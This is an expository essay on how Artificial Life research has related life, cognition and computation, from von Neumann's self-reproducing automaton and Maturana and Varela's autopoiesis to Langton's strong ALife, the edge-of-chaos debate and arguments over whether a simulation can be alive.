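# Life, cognition and computation in Artificial Life: how the field has related them and what depends on the answer

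## What Artificial Life studies, and what it inherited (1948–1986)

Artificial Life (ALife) is the study of life through systems that people make. While most biologists take organisms apart, ALife researchers try to build something that behaves like an organism, or that is one, and they learn a good deal from failed attempts. The field has three branches, named for their materials. Soft ALife uses software, including self-copying programs, simulated creatures and grids of cells that change state by fixed rules. Hard ALife uses machines, mostly robots. Wet ALife uses chemistry, such as droplets and membranes that grow and divide in a dish. The American computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field in 1986 and organized its first conference, at Los Alamos, in 1987, but many of the ideas its members have argued over since are older than the name.

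The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela, one of the people behind those ideas, wrote in *Patterns of Life* (1997) that the purpose of ALife is to contribute to a better scientific theory of life, and that its researchers build artificial living things to prove one claim about life against another. Physics had mostly relied on prediction to decide between claims. Proof by building has a weakness, however, because people must agree on what the builder has built. A program that copies itself gives much stronger support to a claim about reproduction if copying inside a computer is a case of reproduction than if it only depicts one.

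Disagreement on this point comes down to three questions. Is living a kind of computation, so that the right program would be alive? Is everything that lives also cognitive in some degree, so that even a bacterium perceives and knows in its way? And must a thing be alive before it can have a mind? The answers are partly independent. One can consistently hold that life is computation and that bacteria know nothing, or that every cell is cognitive and no program ever will be. The choice affects much practical work, since a researcher who equates life with computation has good reason to write software, while one who thinks that a mind needs a metabolism has reason to work in a chemistry lab.

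### Calculating a loaf, simulating one and baking one

An effective procedure, or algorithm, is a finite list of steps that someone can follow without knowing why they work, as a baker can follow a recipe. When the British mathematician Alan Turing gave the idea an exact form in 1936, a "computer" was still a person whose job was to work through tables of instructions. Turing replaced that person with an imaginary machine that has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. When the machine is in state *i* and reads the symbol *e*, a table fixes the next state *j*, the movement *p* of the tape (one square forward, one back or none) and the symbol *f* that the machine writes. The table of *j*, *p* and *f* for every pair of *i* and *e* defines the machine completely.

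A function is computable if some machine of this kind gives the right output for every input after a finite number of steps. The weight of flour needed for any number of loaves is computable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) point out in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that π is also computable, in the sense that a fixed procedure yields as many of its digits as anyone asks for. Some well-defined questions have no such procedure. The best known is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, for which no Turing machine gives the right answer in every case.

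The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by an effective procedure. Nobody can prove it, because "effective procedure" is an informal notion, but the support for it is strong because every general model of computation that mathematicians have devised, from Church's lambda calculus to register machines and cellular automata, computes the same functions. The physical version of the thesis holds that a Turing machine could also work out the course of any physical process. In the bakery, the original thesis covers the recipe and the baker's arithmetic, while the physical version also covers the dough, with its gas bubbles, stretching gluten and living yeast. The physical version needs separate support, because agreement among models of computation is not evidence about physical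 processes. Some theorists, above all Robert Rosen, have denied that it holds for organisms.

If it does hold, it follows that someone could compute how the dough will rise, but not that the dough is computing. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands insist on distinguishing the claim that a system can be modelled, which is about what people can know and write down, from the claim that it computes, which is about what is going on inside it. Their example, borrowed from the philosopher Tim van Gelder, is the Watt governor, a device on a steam engine whose spinning weights rise as the engine speeds up and so close the steam valve. An engineer can describe the governor in equations and can even write an algorithm that does its job, though less well, but the governor itself does not run an algorithm.

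Multiple realizability is the possibility that one kind of process can occur in different materials. Bakers can knead by hand or by machine, bake with gas or electricity, and raise the dough with yeast or baking soda, and the result is still bread. Computation is the standard example, because gears, valves and silicon chips can all carry out the same program. In the essay *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, the Google researcher Agüera y Arcas answers yes and equates multiple realizability with "platform independence", the fact that any computer can emulate any other, if sometimes very slowly. This is a mathematical result for computers, whereas bakers know only from experience which substitutions work, and some don't. It remains a hypothesis that life depends as little on its materials as a program does.

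The remaining distinction, between simulation and realization, has caused the most trouble. A simulation describes a process, and a realization is an actual instance of it. A good enough program could predict a loaf's crust and crumb to the millimetre, but it would not produce bread. Von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, a doctoral thesis from Dublin City University, takes up a warning from the American theoretical biologist Howard Pattee that a simulation never becomes the thing it simulates, however perfect it is. This is plainly right for bread. But a program that simulates the baker adding up a customer's bill does add up the bill, because a simulated sum is a sum. Strong ALife is the claim that some computer processes would be alive and not merely models of life. Its supporters think that simulating life can produce life, as simulating a sum produces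 a sum, while its opponents think that life is like the loaf.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture in Pasadena, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to reproduce without becoming simpler, as organisms do. This is a puzzle because a machine that makes other machines would seem to need everything that goes into its product and something more, so each generation should be simpler than the one before.

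Von Neumann took his method from Turing, who had shown that a single "universal" machine can do the work of any other. Turing wrote the other machine's table on the tape as a description and designed one machine that reads such descriptions and carries them out. Von Neumann found this too narrow in only one respect, because a Turing machine outputs more tape and he wanted an automaton that outputs other automata. He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers, and he sought an assembly of these parts that would build a copy of itself.

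His design has three working units and a description. The universal constructor, A, receives a description of any automaton, picks the parts out of the reservoir and builds that automaton. The copier, B, receives any description and makes a second one exactly like it, without acting on its contents. The controller, C, decides when each of the others works. Von Neumann called the three together D, so that D = A + B + C. He then supposed that someone writes a description of D, which he called I<sub>D</sub>, and inserts it into D. The result is the complete automaton, E = D + I<sub>D</sub>, which runs as follows:

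1. C passes I<sub>D</sub> to A, and A builds what it describes, a second D.
2. C passes I<sub>D</sub> to B, and B makes a second I<sub>D</sub>.
3. C inserts the new description into the new machine, which makes it a second E, and releases it into the reservoir.

The machine uses the description in two ways. In step 1 it follows the description as instructions, and in step 2 it copies the description without regard to its meaning, much as a baker can either follow a recipe or photocopy it. If the machine could only follow the description, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a historical account of such machines, identifies the double use of the tape as the step that avoids this regress. Von Neumann made the same point about the order of events. D is complete before anyone describes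 it, and I<sub>D</sub> describes only D, never E, so the construction involves no vicious circle.

Von Neumann immediately saw the parallel with genetics, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. The description plays roughly the role of a gene, and the copier performs what he took to be the fundamental act of reproduction, the duplication of the genetic material. Random changes to the description act as mutations. A change in I<sub>D</sub> will usually damage the constructor, the copier or the controller, and the line dies out. But if the description is extended to I<sub>D+F</sub>, so that the machine also builds a further device F as a by-product, a change in the part for F leaves reproduction intact, and every descendant makes F′ instead of F. Von Neumann noted that the comparison is imperfect, since a natural gene probably holds "general cues" and not a complete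 description of the organism. On his original puzzle, he concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity can only make simpler machines, while those above it can make machines as complex as themselves or more so.

The floating parts were awkward to reason about, and after conversations with the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, von Neumann moved the design into a cellular automaton. This is a grid in which each square holds one of a few states and changes it at each time step according to the states of its neighbours. Von Neumann died in 1957 with the work unfinished. His colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed the manuscript, which appeared as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

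No one ran von Neumann's machine until 1994. Umberto Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995) describes the version he built with Renato Nobili, in which the two uses of the description on the tape are easy to see. The machine scans its tape several times. During copying, it reads one bit at a time, and the writing arm sets down a matching square for each. During construction, it reads the bits in groups of five and decodes each group as either a state to give to a square or a movement of the arm. The group 11011 switches the machine from one phase to the next. According to Agüera y Arcas, the body takes up 6,329 squares and the tape 145,315, and one reproduction takes 63 billion time steps. This version differed from von Neumann's because Pesavento extended the original rules so that signals could cross and a square could store one bit, which made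 the design much smaller.

All this made reproduction look like computation. The argument is Turing's with a different output, and the parent passes on a text written in a code. In a cellular automaton, even the difference in output disappears, because building and computing there both consist of changing the states of squares. Agüera y Arcas draws the strongest conclusion, that DNA is literally a program.

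Von Neumann proved only that a machine with a coded description can reproduce in a world that supplies finished parts. He did not prove that reproduction requires such a machine, and Langton later showed, as Pesavento notes, that a pattern can copy itself without being able to construct anything else. Pesavento also considers von Neumann's machines poor models of living beings, because they are rigidly deterministic and tolerate no faults. A yeast cell survives constant damage to its molecules, but the automaton cannot replace a faulty square, and von Neumann's scheme did not require it to. His theory explains how a machine reproduces but assumes that the original machine stays intact.

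In the discussion after the lecture, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a computational theory of mind. He explained that he and Walter Pitts had set out to treat the brain as a Turing machine, and that very simple assumptions about nerve cells were enough to let a nervous system compute any computable number. Von Neumann accepted the result but doubted its value as an explanation. He said that an equivalent network exists for any function of the brain that people can fully put into words, but that it may be too big to fit into the physical universe. "Haven't we lost the true problem in the process?" he asked. How a real nervous system does what it does, with the volume and energy it has, was still an open question.

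### Autopoiesis

In Chile in the early 1970s, Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana proposed to define life by its organization. They complained that biologists had become so absorbed in molecules, genes and evolution that nobody could say what made an organism a single, self-maintaining thing. Randall Beer observes in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that definitions of life usually list either ingredients or characteristics such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. Ingredients cannot distinguish a live cell from one that has just died, and characteristics have exceptions, such as the mule, which is alive but sterile.

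They used "organization" to mean the set of relations among a system's parts that makes it the kind of system it is. Its structure is the particular parts and relations it has at a given moment. A yeast cell in the dough replaces its molecules all the time, so its structure keeps changing, but it remains a yeast cell as long as its organization holds. They used the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, for the organization they took to be common to everything alive. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, define it as a network of processes that produce components. The components must take part in the same network that produced them and make that network a distinct unit in the space where they exist.

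The yeast cell meets both conditions. Its reactions make enzymes and membrane molecules, the enzymes drive the reactions, and the membrane keeps everything close enough together for the reactions to continue. The bakery meets neither condition. It makes bread, and its ovens come from an oven maker. Maturana and Varela called systems like the bakery allopoietic because they produce something other than themselves. A ribosome, the particle that assembles proteins in a cell, is also allopoietic, even though it contains proteins that ribosomes made, because other processes in the cell are needed to put it together.

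The definition does not include reproduction. The three authors argue that there must be a unit before anything can reproduce, so the unit has to be explained first. Evolution comes later still, because it needs a history of reproducing units. This is close to the reverse of von Neumann's order. His automaton builds another automaton but not its own parts, so it would count as allopoietic under the Chilean definition, however many descendants it had. The Hungarian engineer Tibor Gánti, who was also looking for the organization of life at the time, did require a living system to grow and divide. His "chemoton", which dates from 1971, coupled a metabolism and a membrane to a third subsystem, a template molecule that carries heritable information.

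Autopoiesis was also a theory of cognition. In a 1970 essay, Maturana had claimed that living is a process of cognition in all organisms, with or without a nervous system. He reasoned roughly that an autopoietic system can absorb only some disturbances. It responds to these in ways that keep it going, and its responses depend on how it is organized. For Maturana, knowing is acting effectively within this range. On this view, a yeast cell that takes up sugar and keeps its membrane whole knows its surroundings.

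On this account a nervous system is a closed network in which activity leads to further activity. Outside events can disturb it but cannot instruct it, and it does not receive information, encode it and calculate a response. "Input", "code" and "information" are words an observer uses to describe the organism. Maturana and Varela thus directly opposed McCulloch's Turing-machine brain and what Barry McMullin (1992), in *Artificial Knowledge*, calls computationalism, the hypothesis that running the right program on a digital computer is enough to realize a mind. They did not object to mechanism itself, and the 1974 paper describes living systems as a subclass of mechanistic systems. The theory came at the start of what Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe as a half-century shift from a strongly computationalist view of cognition to one that ties it closely to life.

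### The 1974 model

To show that their definition described something possible, Maturana and Varela joined with Ricardo Uribe and wrote a program. It is a small world on a square grid, with three kinds of particle: many substrate particles (S), one or a few catalysts (K) and links (L), which are absent at the start. Some squares are empty. Three things can happen to the particles besides moving about:

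- Composition: K + 2S → K + L. A catalyst next to two substrate particles turns them into a link and stays unchanged itself. Two particles become one, so a hole opens in the grid.
- Concatenation: L + L → L–L. Links that meet can bond. Each holds at most two bonds, at an angle of 90° or more, so they form unbranched chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
- Disintegration: L → 2S. At every time step each link, bonded or free, has the same small probability of falling apart into substrate.

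Under the model's rules of motion, substrate, the lightest particle, can pass through a single thickness of bonded links. Free links and catalysts are heavier and can push substrate aside, but they cannot pass through a bonded chain. Bonded links do not move. If a chain closes around a catalyst, substrate leaks in, the catalyst turns it into links, and the links accumulate inside because they cannot get out. Eventually a link in the ring disintegrates. The loose ends can bond again, with each other or with a nearby free link, and if one of the links from inside drifts into the gap, the ring closes. The ring thus acts as a membrane that holds in the catalyst and the free links, and the catalyst produces the links that repair the membrane.

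A ring needs about ten links to enclose any space, and the authors found that no ring lasted unless each link's probability of disintegrating stayed below about 0.01 per step. At 0.01, the chance that a ring of ten loses at least one link in a given step is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10 percent, so it breaks about every ten steps. With twenty links, the chance is 18 percent. Before a break can be repaired, substrate has to drift in, the catalyst has to make a link, and the link has to drift to the right place. Larger rings break more often and mend no faster, so decay limits how large a ring can be.

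Varela, Maturana and Uribe considered this an example of autopoiesis because of the ongoing production, not the ring's shape. If the program is stopped while the ring is closed, they point out, the unit no longer exists, and what remains is a fixed arrangement in space, a kind of crystal. They also gave a six-step test for whether something is autopoietic. It must have an identifiable boundary, consist of describable components and work mechanistically. The components at the boundary must form it through their own interactions, and the unit must produce those components. The unit must also produce all its other components, except that a component it does not make may still belong if it is permanently necessary for making the others.

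More than twenty years later, Varela returned to the model with McMullin, an engineer in Dublin, and found that the published rules do not produce the published result. In *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis*, McMullin and Varela (1997) report that their new version needed one more interaction, which they called chain-based bond inhibition. The 1974 paper never mentions it, and they recovered it only by reading the unpublished source code of an early version of the program. Von Kamp's plain statement of the rule is that two links cannot bond if either is next to a link that already has two bonds. Without this rule, the free links inside the ring tend to bond with one another. Bonded links cannot move, so they cannot repair the next break in the membrane. With the rule, links near the intact membrane stay free until there is a gap to fill.

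The missing rule was one of several difficulties. The 1974 paper prints its algorithm step by step, but McMullin (1997), in a technical report on the new program, notes so many problems in interpreting it that he set it aside and kept only the general chemistry of substrate, catalyst and link. In the new program, closed cells do arise spontaneously and persist, as they were supposed to in the original, so the discovery of the missing rule corrects the demonstration without overturning it. It does weaken one of the paper's lessons. The paper listed the properties its particles needed (specific interactions, linkage, mobility and decay) as clues for chemists who might look for molecules with the same properties, but the list omitted one that turns out to be essential. McMullin and Varela concluded that researchers who publish results from a software model should also publish the complete software.

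Another objection is that the model's cells are not autopoietic. Nothing in the model produces the catalyst, which is there from the start and never decays, and the cell passes the six-step test only because of the exception in the last step. Von Kamp considers that exception questionable because it contradicts the circular production central to the definition. He also asks what the cell is while its membrane is broken, and concludes that the original entities are not autopoietic. McMullin (2000), in a comparison of autopoiesis with networks of molecules that catalyse one another's formation, had also come to doubt that they were. The objection is a good one by the letter of the definition, and it is awkward that the standard illustration of a concept needs an exemption from it. The model still establishes the narrower but interesting point that a boundary and the process that renews it can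 depend on each other in a system with very few rules.

In a later model, Von Kamp altered the chemistry so that the catalysts multiply and the cells divide, and he regards the resulting entities as autopoietic. *Emergence of autopoietic vesicles able to grow, repair and reproduce* (2023) describes a model without a grid, in which particles gather into closed membranes. A membrane that encloses catalysts and lies near a source of raw material grows, repairs itself and reproduces.

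### A theory against computation, shown in a program

The field that formed in 1987 thus inherited two traditions, which were more closely connected than their doctrines suggest. Maturana and Varela, who set out the theory of autopoiesis in prose in 1973, refused to describe a living cell as a processor of information, but a year later they and Uribe gave the theory its first demonstration with a computer program. They placed the program's grid among the "tessellation automata", the family that includes von Neumann's, and cited his posthumous book. McMullin (2004), in *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis*, calls programs of this kind a core thread in the history of ALife that leads directly back to von Neumann.

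Maturana and Varela could reply that there is no contradiction, because a program can illustrate autopoiesis without implying that living is computing, just as a meteorologist can simulate a storm without believing that storms are computers. But the 1974 paper claims more than illustration. It says that the units on the grid satisfy the autopoietic organization within their own universe, and that the phenomenon is the same whether the components are molecules or symbols in a grid. It also says that one organization can occur in systems with quite different components, an idea known as multiple realizability. Von Kamp, who quotes Maturana and Varela's fuller statement of the idea from 1973, calls it "obviously a functionalist position". Functionalism is the view that what a thing is depends on how its parts work together and not on what they consist of. Most defenders of the computational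 mind were functionalists of this kind.

One further condition separated Maturana and Varela from strong ALife. They wrote in 1973 that an autopoietic system is alive when it exists in physical space, the space of masses, forces and distances. They considered the cell on the grid autopoietic but not alive. Von Kamp defends the condition by arguing that the particles of such a model exist only for the people who interpret the program, whereas molecules exist independently of any interpreter. The philosopher Margaret Boden reads the theory the same way, and in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* she classes autopoiesis among the concepts of life that allow artificial organisms made by biochemistry but exclude living programs.

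The condition that a living system must exist in physical space is hard to justify from within the theory. If organization alone makes a system autopoietic, whatever the system is made of, then anyone defending the condition must explain why the material matters to whether the system is alive. The definition of autopoiesis does not mention masses or forces. A functionalist could accept the rest of the 1974 paper, drop the reference to physical space and conclude that software can be alive. Someone who found that conclusion absurd could infer that the definition had left out something about matter or energy. Both reactions appeared in the following decades, while researchers continued to develop the theory in computer models. For example, *Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) works out mathematically when patterns in a family of cellular automata keep their organization and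 when they disintegrate.

Each of the two inherited models also lacks something the other has. Von Neumann's machine can reproduce and evolve, at least in principle, but cannot repair itself. The 1974 cell can repair itself, though by chance it eventually fails to, and it has no offspring or genes. McMullin argued in his 1992 thesis that no artificial system had yet achieved substantial growth of knowledge through Darwinian evolution, and that doing so would mean combining autopoiesis with the capacity to evolve. He had tried to do this in his own artificial universe, with largely negative results.

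## Life treated as a form of computation (1987–1997)

Biologists have only one example of life to study, because every organism on Earth relies on the same carbon chemistry and shares a common descent. In *Artificial Life*, an essay on the aims of the new field, Langton argued that nobody can tell from a single example which features every living thing must have and which ones organisms on Earth share only by historical accident. He proposed that researchers make further examples themselves, since extraterrestrial life was unlikely to become available for study. He compared this with synthetic chemistry, where chemists had learned a great deal by making compounds that do not occur in nature. ALife would place the "life-as-we-know-it" that biology had studied so far within the much larger range of "life-as-it-could-be".

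### Langton's argument from logical form

The proposal assumes that something made of quite different materials could be alive. Langton based this on the work of Turing, Church and other logicians, who showed early in the twentieth century that one can specify what a machine does as a set of abstract rules, without mentioning what it is made of. He concluded that being a machine depends on "logical form", not material, and he extended the idea to organisms. In a passage that the literary scholar Hayles quotes in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, he says the field's principal assumption is that an organism's logical form can be separated from its material, and that "aliveness" will turn out to belong to the form.

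A general-purpose computer can take on the logical form of any specifiable machine. If being alive depends on logical form alone, then a computer running the right program contains something alive, as strong ALife claims. Langton wrote in 1986 that the field's ultimate goal was to create life in another medium, with models so lifelike that they would count as "examples of life themselves". By 1992, the philosopher Olson (1997) reports in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, Langton was arguing that any list of criteria broad enough to cover all known organisms would also cover certain computer processes, which would then have to count as "actually" alive.

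The field's best-known list of the properties of life, by Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin, has eight entries: being a pattern in space and time, self-reproduction, storage of a self-description, metabolism, interaction with an environment, interdependence of parts, stability under disturbance and the ability to evolve. Larry Yaeger thought that the creatures in PolyWorld, his simulated world, came surprisingly close to meeting all eight and perhaps did. All the entries except metabolism are easy to read as descriptions of form. In a cell, metabolism means taking in matter and energy and turning them into more cell, and it is disputed whether a program's use of processor time is a case of this or only resembles it. Whether Langton's argument succeeds depends on whether "metabolism" can cover both or means only the chemical process. One example of life is too few to show which reading is right,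 so the lack of examples that led Langton to propose ALife also weakens his case for software.

Hayles complains that Langton defines life so that the programs qualify, then calls them alive because they meet his definition. This is a little unfair, since Langton presented the separation of form from matter as an assumption. Bedau (1992), in *Philosophical Aspects of Artificial Life*, more generously described the field as having a working hypothesis that relatively simple models can capture the essential principles of life, and said that nothing guaranteed its success.

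In the same essay, Langton also warned researchers not to mistake the computer, their main tool, for the thing they were studying, and not to characterize life as a "computation". He was thinking of ordinary programs, which follow one central list of steps until they reach an answer. Organisms, by contrast, consist of huge numbers of parts that act at the same time, each on local information, and biologists are interested in their continuing activity, which does not end in an answer. But a parallel program that never reaches an answer is still a program, and a Turing machine can run it. Anyone who thinks such a program could be alive therefore has to accept that some life is computation, even if most programs are nothing like living things.

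### The edge of chaos

Treating organisms as systems that handle information raises the question of what sort of matter can do this. Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, studied the question in cellular automata, the grids of simple cells that von Neumann had used for his self-reproducing machine. A system that computes has to store information, transmit it, and let stored and transmitted information change each other. If the cells soon stop changing, signals cannot travel, and if they change wildly, nothing stays stored. Langton expected computation to be possible somewhere between these extremes, and he introduced a number, lambda (λ), to help find where.

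Suppose that each cell has *K* possible states and that its next state depends on a neighbourhood of *N* cells, including itself. The automaton's rule is then a table with *K<sup>N</sup>* entries, one for each possible arrangement of the neighbourhood. Langton chose one state as the "quiescent" state, a kind of blank background, and counted the number *n* of entries that lead to it. He defined

λ = (*K<sup>N</sup>* − *n*) / *K<sup>N</sup>*

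which is the fraction of entries that lead to any other state. It is 0 when every cell goes blank at once, and 1 − 1/*K* when all the states appear equally often in the table.

In the Game of Life, an automaton devised by the mathematician John Conway, each square is live or dead, so *K* is 2. Its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, so *N* is 9 and the table has 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 entries. A live square stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. There are 28 ways to pick two neighbours out of eight and 56 ways to pick three, so 28 + 56 = 84 entries keep a live square alive and 56 bring a dead one to life, for a total of 140. The other 372 lead to the dead, quiescent state, so λ = (512 − 372) / 512 = 0.273.

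Langton studied how behaviour varies with λ in a ring of 128 cells, each with four possible states and a neighbourhood of five cells. He began with a rule table that turned almost every cell blank, replaced more and more of its entries at random, and ran the automaton at each stage.

| λ | What the ring does | Time steps before it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Freezes or repeats a short cycle | 7–10 |
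| 0.40 | Repeats a cycle of about 40 steps | About 60 |
| 0.45 | Repeats, with some patterns travelling round the ring | Almost 1,000 |
| 0.50 | Repeats eventually | About 12,000 |
| 0.65 | Becomes chaotic | About 10 |
| 0.75 | Looks random | 1 |

At intermediate values of λ, travelling patterns can serve as signals and stationary ones as memory, and patterns change each other when they collide. Langton compared the change from order to disorder with the melting of a solid, and proposed that computation can arise spontaneously in matter close to such a transition. He also suggested that life may have begun there, and that through evolution organisms gained control over the conditions that keep them between order and chaos. If he was right, it is no accident that living things resemble computers. But he acknowledged that different rule tables become chaotic at different values of λ, and that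 many jump straight from order to chaos.

In 1988, the physicist Norman Packard had already published an experiment that seemed to support the idea. He used a genetic algorithm, a procedure that scores a population of candidate solutions, discards the worst and replaces them with mutated recombinations of the rest. His candidates were rules for a ring of two-state cells, in which each cell responds to itself and to three neighbours on either side. The task was to turn every cell to 1 if more than half started as 1s, and to 0 otherwise. This is difficult because each cell responds to only seven cells, while the correct answer depends on all of them. Packard put the transitions to chaos at λ values of about 0.25 and 0.80. His initial rules were spread evenly over all values of λ, and after 100 generations they had clustered around 0.23 and 0.83. He concluded that when survival requires complex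 computation, evolution tends to select rules near the edge of chaos.

Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, repeated Packard's experiment as closely as they could, though they could not obtain all of his settings. Each run had a population of 100 rules, each written as a string of 128 bits, with one bit for each possible neighbourhood. They tried every rule on a ring of 149 cells from 300 random starting patterns, exactly half of which had a majority of 1s, and scored it by the average share of cells that ended in the right state. The best 50 rules passed unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 50 by splicing pairs of parents and flipping about four bits in each offspring. Thirty runs of 100 generations produced 3,000 final rules.

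The rules clustered around λ values of 0.43 and 0.57, well away from both transitions. In *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber report that about 66 percent of Packard's final rules lay in the bands around the transitions, compared with only 5 of their own 3,000.

They also explained why good rules for this task should have λ close to 0.5. A rule with λ below 0.5 has more entries that produce 0s than 1s, so it reduces the number of 1s in some starting patterns where 1s are the majority. If that number falls below half, a rule that otherwise works will go on to turn everything to 0s, which is the wrong answer. Because the task treats 1s and 0s alike, the same reasoning applies in reverse above 0.5. The best known rule for the task, which Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed by hand, has a λ of exactly 0.5 and scored about 0.98, while the evolved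 rules never exceeded 0.95. The evolved rules ended slightly to either side of 0.5 because they relied on a shortcut. Some turned everything to 0s unless there was a large block of 1s, which they then expanded, and others did the same with 0s and 1s swapped.

Mitchell and colleagues also found that the population drifted most of the way to 0.5 within ten generations even without selection, when the program chose survivors at random. This happened because most possible rules lie near 0.5. They suspected that Packard's population had not settled because his procedure had a much higher mutation rate and regularly added new random rules.

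The argument from symmetry is stronger evidence than the failed replication because it does not depend on the settings of a genetic algorithm. It shows that a rule can perform a complex computation far from the edge of chaos, and that Packard had chosen a task unsuited to testing the idea. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that it does not show the edge of chaos is unimportant, and noted that the Game of Life, which can carry out any computation, lies near a transition. But one such automaton does not establish a general link, and they had re-examined the only published experiment connecting λ with computing ability. Langton's proposal about the origin of life thus remained speculation, while the case for strong ALife was unaffected because it had never depended on λ. In *Life and Computation*, the computer scientist Ackley looks back on the episode as science working properly, with a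 bold conjecture, a supporting experiment and a correction.

### Rasmussen's argument for life in a computer

The Danish physicist Steen Rasmussen set out that case as a series of numbered claims at the field's second workshop. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, reproduces them, and in simpler words they run as follows:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process.
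2. Life is a physical process.
3. Criteria exist for telling living things from non-living ones.
4. An artificial organism must perceive a reality, R<sub>2</sub>, that is as real to it as ours, R<sub>1</sub>, is to us.
5. R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> have the same ontological status, so neither is more real than the other.
6. By studying the details of various R<sub>2</sub>s, people can learn about the basic properties of realities in general, including their own.

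Claims 1 to 3 are supposed to show that life can exist in a computer, and the others are supposed to show that such life would matter to science.

Nobody has proved the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer can simulate any physical process. Rennard mentions mathematical results on idealized analogue networks that could compute more than a Turing machine can, but adds that building them seems impossible. He doubts that measurement could ever settle the matter, because a critic can always say that a finer measurement would show nature to be continuous, and a supporter can always say that it would show discrete steps. But the argument needs only the processes that matter to life to be computable, closely enough to preserve whatever makes them living.

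The least controversial of the six is that life is a physical process, since hardly any biologist now believes in a separate life force. It is less certain that criteria for life exist. Life presumably emerged gradually from chemistry, so there were probably half-living things for which no criterion gives a clear answer. Existing criteria also disagree. Schrödinger's idea that organisms hold off decay by drawing on their surroundings would count candle flames as alive. Bedau proposes that what is primarily alive is a population that keeps finding new ways to adapt, so individual organisms count as alive only through their connection to such a population.

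A vague boundary would not defeat the argument, because some things are clearly alive. The more serious difficulty is that the conclusion does not follow even if claims 1 to 3 are true. They show that a computer can simulate life, as it can simulate a storm. To conclude that a computer can contain life, one must also assume that a good enough simulation of something living is itself alive, and this assumption is easy to miss. According to the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich, whom Rennard quotes, ALife researchers used the thesis that any physical process "can be thought of as a computation" and that a computational medium can therefore re-create it. "Re-create" is a much stronger claim than "simulate". Some criteria for life also rule out programs from the start. Maturana and Varela require a living thing to exist in physical space, which is a criterion in Rasmussen's sense, and no program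 meets it.

If R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> have equal status, creatures that are alive in R<sub>2</sub> are alive without qualification. But someone who thinks a simulated storm is only a description of a storm will think the same of a simulated world, so Rasmussen cannot take equal status for granted. The claim about perception has a similar weakness, because it assumes there is an organism in the computer. His last claim is the safest and does not need the others, since physicists learn about the real world from simulations without believing that the simulated worlds exist.

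### Whether a simulation can be the real thing

The dispute over this missing step began in the proceedings of the first ALife conference, where Langton argued that a simulation of life could be alive and Howard Pattee expressed doubts. Pattee's warning that a simulation never turns into what it simulates became the standard objection. But in a passage that Olson quotes, Pattee also considers treating the computer's symbols as an environment in its own right. He observes that people do not confine life to the Earth or to carbon, and asks why they should restrict it to "non-symbolic environments".

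Bedau used other examples to draw the same contrast as the loaf and the sum. A simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, but a computer that simulates jazz improvisation seems to produce real jazz, and a theorem-proving program produces real proofs. Proofs and tunes are patterns, whereas a hurricane has to move air. We cannot determine from Pattee's warning whether life is more like a proof or a hurricane.

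Bedau found the functionalist view of life attractive because processes such as metabolism and adaptation would seem to count as living whatever material carried them out, on Earth or elsewhere. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who examined what ALife could learn from functionalism in the philosophy of mind, insisted on separating the claim that computers are useful for studying life, which few people deny, from the claim, quoted by Rennard, "that computers are instances of biological process". Functionalism alone does not justify moving from the first claim to the second, because a simulation may be unable to do a job that several materials can do. Wings, for example, can be made of feathers, skin or aluminium, but they all have to push air, and a simulated wing does not push any.

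A functionalist can answer that whether a program really does what a living thing does depends on the job. When a program copies itself, the computer's memory really does hold two copies afterwards. If the copies vary and some multiply faster than others, they really differ in reproduction. This answer works well for heredity and evolution, but much less well for metabolism, whose job is to capture energy and build a body. Functionalists who want to count software as alive must therefore either leave metabolism out of the definition of life or find something in the computer that does the same job.

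The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad pressed the physical side of the objection in 1994. He argued that digital organisms are systems of symbols that people can consistently interpret as alive, and that they are "no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot", since the heat exists only in the interpretation. The philosopher Brian Keeley replied, in a passage Olson quotes, that a computer is a physical machine, and that if what goes on inside one is lifelike, this is because of the machine's physical properties rather than its computational ones. Keeley is right that a running program is a physical process with physical effects. But those effects are changes of voltage in a chip, and it takes a further argument to show that they amount to metabolism or growth, just as a chip that warms up while simulating a furnace does not become a furnace. Keeley's reply also rules out Langton's ideal of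 life in a purely virtual medium, because if life in a computer depends on the machine's physical properties, computation alone is not enough for life.

### What kind of thing a digital organism would be

Olson thought that both sides should have asked what a digital organism is, and where it is, if anywhere, before asking whether it is alive. He considered four answers and used an elephant as an example to test most of them.

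The answer he heard most often was that digital organisms are patterns of pure information. A pattern in this sense is what a programmer copyrights, rather than any particular copy. Such a pattern cannot change, since corrupting a copy of a program leaves the program itself unaffected. But organisms grow, metabolize and die, so calling a program alive is like calling the species *Elephas maximus* alive in addition to the individual elephants. An elephant also embodies patterns of information, and if patterns could be alive, there would be an informational elephant as well as the physical one.

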